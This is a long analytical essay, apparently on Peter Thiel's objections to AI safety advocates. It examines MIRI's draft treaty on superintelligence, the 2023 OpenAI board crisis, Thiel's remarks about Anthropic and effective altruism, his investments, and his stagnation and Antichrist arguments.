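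Bostrom's remarks about timing give Thiel's suspicion more support. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. But he also says that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Anyone who thinks the hypothesis fairly likely will feel pushed towards building the system. Bostrom says almost nothing about the arguments against doing so, partly because he considers them well known.

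Those arguments matter a good deal here because a permanent tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe. Thiel is right that little would be gained by escaping one disaster through another. But he also needs an argument for his suggestion that world tyranny may be worse than Armageddon, since people might one day overthrow a tyranny, however unlikely that seemed, but could not recover from extinction.

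The economist Robin Hanson (2018) challenged Bostrom without invoking Armageddon. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, he doubted that technology was bringing the world closer to something like the easy bomb and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, the case for exceptional powers weakens, because it depends on how likely Bostrom's hypothesis is to be true.

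### The ban that Yudkowsky wants

Yudkowsky's position is different, because he does want a worldwide ban, though he called for it only after Thiel had attacked him at Oxford. By 29 March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Musk, had signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter was "asking for too little". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the shutdown of the big clusters of chips that make them possible. He argued that governments should enforce the moratorium by military means if necessary, and the article includes a line about nuclear powers being "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such training.

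If a large training run could well kill everyone, some risk of war is worth taking to prevent it. But a government that was wrong about the danger could start a war for nothing.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will go extinct. That November four MIRI researchers set out what a ban would look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Both this draft and an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrow from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the MIRI draft makes it possible to test Thiel's charge clause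 by clause.

The draft limits computing power because nobody can tell before training what a new model will be able to do. The number of operations used in training is a rough guide to a model's abilities and is easier to measure. Countries would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is strict enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used three times as much. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

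To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold without much trouble, but would find the higher one impractical.

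The draft would also have countries ban research on more efficient training and better AI chips, including teaching and publishing it, while allowing research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year as programmers find better methods, so a limit on chips alone would soon become useless. Officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and track their employment, and some organisations would have American and Chinese auditors on the premises.

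A council, initially of the United States and China, would run the system, and each country could veto its decisions. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If a country or group seemed to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the offender's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft forbids them to use such an attack as a pretext for annexing territory or changing a government.

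### From a treaty to a world state

A world government in the ordinary sense can make laws on any subject and has its own forces to enforce them. MIRI's coalition would not be one, because it would have authority only over AI and would rely on its members' soldiers. But Thiel also uses the phrase for a web of global rules that nobody can escape, and this treaty is meant to be inescapable. Countries that never signed it would still face attack if they tried to build superintelligence.

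Governments have accepted intrusive treaties before and remained sovereign. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. The Soviet Union and the United States let each other's inspectors watch missile factories, and the 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. None of these arrangements grew into a world state, and governments could leave such treaties, as the United States did in 2019 when it abandoned its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

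The same history is less reassuring about whether a ban would work. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea signed, withdrew and built a bomb despite sanctions. The world has survived these failures so far, but MIRI believes it could not survive one superintelligence. MIRI therefore needs an agreement that is much harder to evade or leave than earlier ones, and the stricter that agreement is, the less reassuring the comparison with them becomes. Scher and colleagues partly admit this by presenting the precedents as evidence that governments can set up such arrangements, without claiming that they prove a ban would succeed.

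The withdrawal clause shows the difficulty. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, as a sovereign state should be able to. But it would first have to hand over its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or destroy them under supervision, and it could still be attacked after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence. These conditions go beyond anything the drafters readily found in earlier treaties. Small countries would also object that the council could amend the treaty by agreement among its own members, so at the start two governments could change the rules for everyone else.

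In practice, though, the United States and China would be hard to coerce, because each would have a veto and a nuclear arsenal. The result would look more like two great powers jointly policing one technology than a single state ruling the earth, but people in countries such as Brazil or Belgium might not find that reassuring.

Thiel's best reply would be that AI, unlike a missile, is a general-purpose technology, useful in nearly every kind of work and trained on hardware that has many other uses. A ban lasting decades would therefore have to reach further into ordinary life than any arms treaty has. The drafters have a good answer for now, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. A data centre with 100,000 chips is also hard to hide, and the ban would not cover phones or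 game consoles.

That answer gets weaker with time unless the research ban holds. If training keeps getting three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a cluster too small to require monitoring could then train it in a week. Eventually home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and say that trying would "certainly" not be "morally desirable".

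The treaty's effect on freedom therefore depends heavily on whether governments can stop people from finding better methods. Perhaps 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and inspectors could plausibly monitor that many. But tens of thousands attend the main conferences, and millions know the basics. The drafters concede that a few people with ordinary equipment might develop a different approach to AI in secret. Governments would then have to give up the ban or start watching private homes. In Bostrom's terms, a danger from a few powerful actors would have become a danger from anybody, which is the kind his Panopticon was meant to address.

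MIRI can reply that anyone who fears surveillance should want governments to act while dangerous AI still needs a building full of expensive chips, because later controls will be more intrusive. This is a reasonable point, but it weakens as models improve. The drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. Once models can do a substantial share of AI research, a treaty would also have to cover how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls.

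Scher and colleagues also argue that going without a treaty is the greater danger to freedom, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might leave between one and ten people with unchecked power. This argument is slightly at odds with MIRI's own views, since MIRI expects nobody to keep control of such a machine. It should trouble Thiel more than MIRI, because he thinks the talk of extinction is overdone, and if owners can control these machines, his 2018 worry about concentrated power becomes urgent.

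The ban is supposed to end once researchers have had years of success on alignment problems and experts agree that their methods work, among other conditions. But because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could refuse to relax it. Thiel could fairly ask what would happen if one of them came to like the arrangement.

At Oxford, Thiel offered the students no detailed alternative. According to agoat4zazzie, he told them during questions that he wanted a future that was "not dystopian, not Luddite", and that avoided both Armageddon and "the totalitarian lockdown". An existential-risk researcher replied with the article *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). If the title is right, preventing the end of the world requires some compulsion, and the disagreement is over how much.

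### Safety advocates who want less

Many people who fear AI favor much less compulsion than MIRI does. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. Holding that view does not commit anyone to supporting a treaty. Many safety advocates ask only for national laws requiring companies to test their models or disclose what they find, and a government can pass such laws without consulting other governments.

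Scher and colleagues describe several rival plans before rejecting them as too weak. Some people want governments to license the most powerful systems. Others, including Vitalik Buterin, the former Thiel fellow who became a large donor to MIRI, want to strengthen defences against misuse early. A few want to merge the leading projects into one international effort, which is closer to what Thiel fears. Some want to race ahead while holding their rivals back. Scher and colleagues cite an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of this last plan. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%, yet the strategy is close to the one Thiel recommended in 2007.

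## Thiel's warnings about effective altruists in OpenAI and Anthropic

Thiel was also warning in private that Yudkowsky's ideas had taken hold inside AI companies. In mid-November 2023, he sat beside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a birthday party for Thiel's husband in Los Angeles. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey opens *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, with their conversation. Thiel told Altman that he was failing to see what had happened to his staff. "Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff," he said, according to the Journal's report on the book, as quoted by The Decoder.

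According to Hagey, Thiel had said much the same at earlier dinners and had predicted that "the AI safety people" would destroy OpenAI. Altman replied that this had been somewhat true of Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company, but that they had got rid of Musk, who left in 2018. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November, within days of the party.

The timing made Thiel look prophetic. Whether he understood the danger correctly depends on why the board acted, and much of the evidence about its motives became public only two years later.

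### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its six directors had a duty to humanity that came before any duty to investors. Four of them voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not know about the vote. The board's statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

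Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which was also the main early funder of her research centre at Georgetown. McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement had also openly sought a place on the board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky became a director as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and another OpenAI researcher, both of whom advised Open Philanthropy. Toner joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left.

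So the movement did have influence at OpenAI, as Thiel had warned. But Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo had comparable ties to effective altruism.

At first, many observers thought the dispute was about safety. Three days after Altman's dismissal, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic strongly supported the theory of a split between people at OpenAI who wanted to sell products quickly and others who wanted to proceed with caution. That same day Emmett Shear, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, said he had checked and the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

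Later evidence mostly supports Shear's account. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors and found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review is not conclusive, because OpenAI's new board commissioned it and published only the summary. Sutskever's sworn testimony is harder to dismiss. In October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed writing the directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who has since investigated Altman at length, also gives alleged dishonesty as the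 cause in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*.

Some of Altman's alleged lies were about safety. According to Hagey, Altman told a board meeting in late 2022 that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution, and Altman complained that it had harmed OpenAI. Toner later said that Altman had then misled other directors to push her off the board.

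Directors who worry about AI catastrophe will probably take a false statement about a safety check more seriously than those who don't, so Toner's and McCauley's beliefs may have affected how they weighed the evidence against Altman. But directors wouldn't need to have been programmed to object to such a statement. An airline's directors would also object if their chief executive misreported an inspection.

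The best evidence for Thiel's interpretation comes from the weekend after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger that would put Anthropic, a rival founded by Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive of it. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Sutskever recalled, Toner answered to the effect that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Toner has disputed his account of the merger talks. Even so, OpenAI's charter put humanity's interests first, and Thiel had some reason to think that a few directors might take that literally.

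The staff did not behave as Thiel's warning implied they would. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many had a financial motive, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Some signatories took AI risk seriously, and Sutskever himself signed. But if Yudkowsky had programmed half the company, a large part of it should have welcomed the disruption. Altman returned after five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

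### The election remark

By 2026 Thiel had turned his attention to Anthropic. On 30 June, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, he said that Anthropic would rig the 2028 presidential election for the Democrats. The festival did not record the panel but let reporters take notes. CNN's account, Tommy Walters's *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (2026), focuses on Thiel's attack on the pope.

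Kew (2026) gives the fullest wording in *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig*, an article on the fiercely pro-Trump website The Gateway Pundit. Kew quotes Thiel calling Anthropic a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race". Thiel thought it could "completely outwit" any attempt by Musk to resist through his social network, X. In *Peter Thiel Called the Pope a Communist*, developia, a blogger much less friendly to Thiel, quotes some of the same phrases and adds that the audience laughed and that Thiel offered no proof. Anthropic declined to comment and pointed reporters to an earlier statement on elections and political bias.

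Thiel may have been half joking, but the partisan part of his accusation has some basis. Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and, as Kew notes, has compared Donald Trump to a feudal warlord. But many business leaders have strong political opinions, and Amodei's don't show that he plans to steal an election.

*AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, had already reported that three groups advising Anthropic on election safeguards, one of them a centre-right think tank, had received substantial money from left-leaning organisations. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude, its AI model, to treat different political viewpoints equally. In Anthropic's own test, published in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Musk's Grok 4 and above OpenAI's GPT-5. A company's test of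 its own product is limited evidence, though the two rivals whose models scored higher have little reason to complain about it.

An experiment that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 suggests that chatbots can influence voters. More than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot about the 2024 candidates. When it argued for Harris, likely Trump voters moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than political advertising usually has. However, participants knew that they were talking to an AI and had agreed to discuss the election with it. To repeat the result nationally, Anthropic would have to get millions of undecided voters into such conversations, and anyone could test Claude for the bias. A secret campaign run with unreleased models would be harder to detect, but no report from Aspen mentions evidence of one.

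The remark is also awkward for Thiel because if a company can win the AI race and then decide who governs the United States, AI is already dangerous enough to need some outside check. Many safety advocates fear that a company could gain this kind of power, and Thiel had a similar fear when he called AI communist in 2018. At Aspen he directed it at one company and its politics, but whichever company won the race would have the same power.

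### "Brainwashed"

Three months later, Thiel returned to the wider charge in closed-door lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October. Politico obtained recordings. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), drawing on Politico's report, quotes him as saying that the ideology of effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

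Several of Anthropic's early investors and trustees had ties to effective altruism or AI safety advocacy. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had long supported MIRI, led its first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested early. The following year, Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist in business and later convicted of fraud, invested about $500 million through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic also created a trust with the power to choose a majority of its board. One of the first five trustees, Zach Robinson, went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and another had been a managing director of GiveWell.

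Anthropic's leaders have equally close personal ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was an early signer of a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away at least a tenth of his income. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, married Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025. All the company's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic has distanced itself from the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and called it a bit outdated. Several effective altruists found this disingenuous, given the company's past funders and friends. An outsider would have learned very little about Anthropic's connection to the movement from her answer, although it is possible to share a movement's concerns without wanting its label, particularly after the FTX scandal.

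Even influence on this scale isn't brainwashing. Calling it that dismisses a belief because of how people came to hold it, without showing whether the belief is true. Effective altruists have recruited for AI safety by ordinary means, with books, career advice, fellowships and grants, and people who were already worried have sought out jobs in the field. Others, such as Hinton and Bengio, reached similar conclusions without the movement's help.

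Thiel could make the point better in Girard's terms. People copy one another's beliefs as well as their desires, and the early safety community was a small group whose members lived together, married one another and paid one another's salaries. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers. This is a fair reason to discount their consensus, but it applies equally to investors and engineers who tell each other that AI is safe and stand to get rich if others believe it.

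### What Anthropic has done with its money

If effective altruism had captured Anthropic in the way Thiel suggests, the company should by now be holding AI back. In 2022 it finished an early version of Claude and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale four months later. Anthropic has since raised tens of billions of dollars and built some of the most capable models in the world.

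In July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of its scientists, said that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Yudkowsky had long rejected that reasoning, and Thiel had made a very similar argument against Bill Joy in 2007.

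Anthropic has sometimes put principle ahead of revenue. Katie Harbath, a technology-policy writer, describes it as the only leading AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, at a significant cost. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thiel might be expected to approve, since in 2019 he accused Google of treason, or something close to it, for helping China while refusing to work with the Pentagon. But Anthropic also limited military use of Claude, and Fortune (2026) warned that its dispute with the Trump administration over those limits could make its shares harder to sell to the public. The limits are closer to what Thiel disliked at Google, though they do not stop anyone from building AI.

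Effective altruism seems to have affected who founded Anthropic, how they arranged its ownership and what they worry about in public, but it has not made them stop developing AI. Critics of the movement from the opposite side to Thiel, including MIRI, object to this. They think safety-minded people have made the AI race they feared look respectable and recruited talented researchers into it.

### Thiel's own investments

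Thiel has also helped fund the AI race, which he entered through Yudkowsky. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in London wanted to build a machine with the full range of human abilities, but could find almost nobody to fund it. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had decided to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess. "I knew that he loved chess," he told reporters (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2023). Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in the three men's company, DeepMind, and became its first major backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

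Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to a profile carried by DT Next, and has suggested that he might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky considers the founding of OpenAI a disaster. His warnings persuaded several ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and that someone responsible should build it first. So the influence that Thiel complained about at the 2023 dinner was present from the start, and its largest effect had been to bring more money and talent into AI.

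OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 named Thiel among donors who had together committed $1 billion. It did not say how much each had promised, and the nonprofit eventually received far less than the total. Thiel also had a long connection with Altman, whose first venture fund he had backed in 2012. Donors received no shares in OpenAI, but *TechCrunch* reported in April 2023 that Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, was buying into the company at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. If the report is right, Thiel was warning Altman about a company in which his own firm held a stake, and a victory for "the AI safety people" might have cost that firm a lot of money.

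In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and named Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, as one of the firms that co-led the round. Four months later, Thiel told the Aspen audience that Anthropic would rig an election.

Founders Fund's investment in Anthropic makes Thiel's warning harder to take at face value, because a person who truly expected the company to seize control of American politics would have a strong reason not to finance it. Thiel is not reported to have mentioned the stake in Aspen or Nashville. He may not have made the decision to invest himself, since Founders Fund has several partners, and he could think a company politically dangerous and still expect it to make money. A financial motive does not explain the warning well, because an investor gains nothing by frightening the public about his own holding.

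In the third quarter of 2025, Thiel's hedge fund, Thiel Macro, sold its entire holding in the chipmaker Nvidia, worth about $100 million. Investors often sell for reasons unrelated to their view of a technology, but the sale counts against the idea that everything Thiel says about AI serves his portfolio.

### The companies' call to slow down

In an essay published in September 2026, shortly before the Nashville lectures, Amodei asked the industry to deliberately slow how quickly its models gain new capabilities, so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk both publicly supported the idea. In 2023 Thiel had warned one of these chief executives about his employees, but now the chief executives themselves wanted to slow down. Tuddenham observes that Thiel's hard line increasingly sets him apart from the people building the technology.

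Thiel could take this as proof that the brainwashing had reached the leaders. That is plausible for Amodei, but Altman has called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement", and he had survived an attempt to remove him that many people blamed on the movement. Musk was warning about AI before most effective altruists had heard of OpenAI. Thiel would have to define the movement's influence very broadly to include all three.

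Self-interest is a better objection. If Anthropic is winning, as Thiel says, its rivals would be glad to see it slow down, and all the leading companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Competitors who agree to hold back a product also risk breaking antitrust law. These are good reasons to examine the details of any agreement, but they don't explain as well why Amodei, who has the most to lose from a slower race, proposed it.

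Thiel's old objection to a ban, that only a world-state could enforce it, does not apply directly to a few companies that choose to slow down, since they can change their minds. But a Chinese laboratory, or an American start-up with enough chips, could refuse to join and use the pause to catch up. The companies would then have to resume the race or ask governments to restrain everyone, and Thiel's objection would matter again. He would also have to say what he prefers, because he can no longer answer, as he did in 2014, that general AI is probably a long way off. In a September 2026 interview with Mathias Döpfner, he said that he had changed his mind "to some extent" about technological stagnation, and that people were now debating whether AI was advancing too quickly.

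## The argument of the 2024 and 2025 interviews

The stagnation thesis is where Thiel's case against the safety advocates begins, so any change of mind about it affects the rest. He had made that case most fully in three earlier conversations. In February 2024 he spoke with the economist Tyler Cowen in Miami for the podcast Conversations with Tyler. That October, Peter Robinson recorded a two-part interview with him for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, and in June 2025 he talked to Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. Thiel jumps between subjects and never sets out the argument in order, but it comes to roughly this:

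1. Technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970.
2. A society without growth becomes a fight over fixed shares, and drifts towards authoritarian rule.
3. AI is almost the only field still moving quickly.
4. A world tyranny would win people's consent through their fear of catastrophe.
5. So those who spread fear of AI and try to slow it prepare the way for such a tyranny, whatever they intend.

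Thiel reaches this conclusion while accepting that AI is dangerous. He told Cowen that apocalyptic fears about it "deserve to be taken seriously", and he told Robinson that if he had to score the debate in Silicon Valley, the effective altruists were winning. His example was the armed drone. An enemy can jam the signal between a drone and its operator, so armies have a reason to make drones autonomous. He complained that people who worry about existential risk are not apocalyptic enough, because most of them worry about only one danger. He would add totalitarian world government, which he considers as big a danger as all the technological ones.

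### A slower world

In the science fiction of Thiel's childhood, people of the twenty-first century had flying cars, supersonic travel and cures for most diseases. He told Robinson that there has instead been great progress in "this world of bits" and much less in "the world of atoms". He judges this mainly by living standards, and says that the average millennial has a harder time than their parents had at the same age. He also argues that there are perhaps a hundred times as many people with PhDs as in 1924, so even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, the average PhD must be 99% less productive.

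Productivity figures support the general claim. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by roughly half that over the next two decades. Growth sped up around the turn of the century and then slowed again. The claim about millennials is weaker, because progress between generations has slowed but not stopped. The economists Kevin Corinth and Jeff Larrimore found in 2024 that American millennials in their late thirties had a median household income 18% higher, after inflation, than the previous generation at that age. The baby boomers' gain over their predecessors had been 27%.

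The PhD calculation exaggerates the fall because many inventors in 1924 had no doctorate. Output per researcher really has fallen, but it has fallen in computing too. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By Thiel's measure, the one field he exempts from stagnation has also been stagnating. Discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out. Thiel associates this explanation with Cowen and suspects it is an excuse for the baby boomers.

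Thiel's preferred explanation for the slowdown is fear, though he also blames regulation and bad schools. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), an interview with three of the magazine's editors, he said that people began trying to slow science down in the 1970s, in a delayed reaction to nuclear weapons. He dislikes the result but does not think the fear was foolish. He told Robinson that in a world with flying cars, the two of them might not be alive to discuss it. The Cuban missile crisis ended well in 1962, but Thiel wondered whether it would have done so every time. This concession is awkward for him because it implies that the slowdown he criticizes may have prevented a global catastrophe.

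### Growth and freedom

Thiel told Robinson that some technologies are dangerous but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them". Without growth, he expected "a zero sum nasty Malthusian society" in which people could gain only at others' expense and politics would become more autocratic.

This view has respectable support. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that societies tend to become more tolerant and democratic when most people see their living standards rising, and less so when they don't. Germany after 1929 is the obvious example. But the same depression brought Franklin Roosevelt to power in the United States and the Social Democrats in Sweden, and Japan is still a democracy after growing very slowly since the early 1990s. China grew faster than almost any country in history and is still a one-party state, which Robinson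 himself mentioned as a disappointment to those who had expected growth to bring democracy. Slow growth seems to make authoritarian politics somewhat more likely, but Thiel's argument assumes a much stronger effect. Very few AI safety advocates want economic growth to stop, in any case.

The claim is harder to defend because Thiel draws on René Girard, who argued that people want things because others want them. If that is right, having more of everything won't end rivalry. Thiel made this point to Cowen with examples from Shakespeare. The Montagues and Capulets are "alike in dignity", and he thinks that is why they hate each other, while Hamlet admires men who will fight over an eggshell. Giving such people more of what they are fighting over would not calm them. Growth might still help by giving people different things to pursue, which is similar to Thiel's advice that founders avoid competition.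 In that case the variety of new technologies matters more than the rate of growth, and an economy in which everyone chases AI may not be very peaceful.

### The last source of growth

Thiel told Douthat, "If you don't have A.I., wow, there's just nothing going on." Six months later he was less enthusiastic, telling The Spectator that he disliked all sorts of things about the AI revolution. He said a few big companies might capture most of the returns. He thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to make them more productive, and that many people would therefore experience it as zero-sum, the condition that growth was supposed to relieve. But he said that if society had no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

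Thiel expected moderate growth from AI. He told Robinson in 2024 that AI was on a par with the internet in the late 1990s, and he repeated the estimate to Douthat in 2025, calling AI more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He was not sure it was enough to end the stagnation, and he told the Spectator's editors that he did not think it was big enough to solve the American budget deficit.

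These estimates weaken his case against the safety advocates, because he has to assume that AI is more powerful when he weighs the harm of a slowdown than when he weighs the danger of AI itself. If AI is only as important as the internet, it will probably not kill everyone, but slowing it for a few years would not lead to tyranny either. If it is powerful enough to rescue a stagnant civilisation, it may well be powerful enough to destroy one.

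He could avoid the difficulty if AI's economic benefits arrived long before its worst risks. But the reason for moderation he gave Douthat was that Silicon Valley overrates intelligence. Plenty of clever people already exist, he said, and things are stuck anyway, perhaps because society does not tolerate unconventional thinkers. A clever but conformist AI might not change much. That is a reasonable doubt about how quickly machines would cure diseases or take over the world, but it applies to AI's economic benefits as much as to its dangers.

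In Miami, Thiel himself objected when a questioner treated AI as the only technology that mattered. He said that in the 1960s "technology" had also meant new medicines, spaceships, supersonic aircraft and better crops, and that the word had narrowed first to computers and then to AI, which was a sign of stagnation. If he is right, the remedy is to speed up progress in the other fields. Governments could approve drugs faster or license more nuclear reactors without changing any rules about AI, and a person who fears superintelligence can support both.

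### How fear would win consent

Thiel draws his account of the coming tyranny partly from two novels. In Vladimir Solovyov's *A Short Tale of the Antichrist* (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World* (1907), a brilliant and apparently benevolent man becomes ruler of the world. Thiel admires both books but objects that neither explains why everyone submits. In both, the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember, and people hand over their souls.

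In the second part of the Hoover Institution interview, Thiel told Robinson that the atomic bomb supplied the missing motive, because people will accept powers they would have refused in 1750 if the alternative is the end of everything. Robinson played a short film from 1946 in which American scientists were already presenting the choice as "One World or None". Thiel was blunter with Douthat, saying that the way for the Antichrist to take over the world is that "you talk about Armageddon nonstop". The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a hostile newsletter article, quotes that remark. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a friendlier piece by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, quotes another sentence from the same interview, in which Thiel calls one-world governance the "default political solution" to every existential risk.

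Thiel also uses this argument to defend his religious vocabulary. He thinks "One world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon" are the same question, but the secular version makes one world sound like the only sane answer. In the biblical version both answers are bad, so people look for a third. He compares this search to Odysseus steering between the monster Scylla and the whirlpool Charybdis.

Thiel's reasons for fearing a world state are mostly familiar liberal ones. He argues that absolute power corrupts, that such a state would have no rival to check it, and that it would have high taxes and be "like East Germany with no escape". He takes two further ideas from Girard. The first is that a world state would be the largest possible crowd, and he says that belief in the madness of crowds is found in the Bible but not in Enlightenment thought. The second is that the Antichrist would imitate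 Christ, promising the peace and tolerance that Christianity had failed to deliver. Thiel therefore expected the Antichrist to present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, "as an effective altruist". He does not object to helping strangers, as the Good Samaritan did, but he thinks that forcing everyone to do so turns the idea into its opposite.

People do surrender liberties when they are afraid, and rulers have often exploited this. Hitler used the burning of the Reichstag in 1933 to suspend civil rights within a day. But this happened inside one country, and Germans were afraid of other people. The best global test of Thiel's idea came in 1946, when fear of the atomic bomb was new and intense. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because it feared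 American domination more than the bomb, and the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads. Later arms treaties did not create a world state either.

Cowen raised a similar doubt in Miami. He thought disorder was much more likely than a global dictatorship, and found it hard to imagine China taking over India or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he too would have predicted chaos. Instead, he said, there was little terrorism and much surveillance, including the Patriot Act and close monitoring of money. He added that it had become hard even to have an illegal Swiss bank account.

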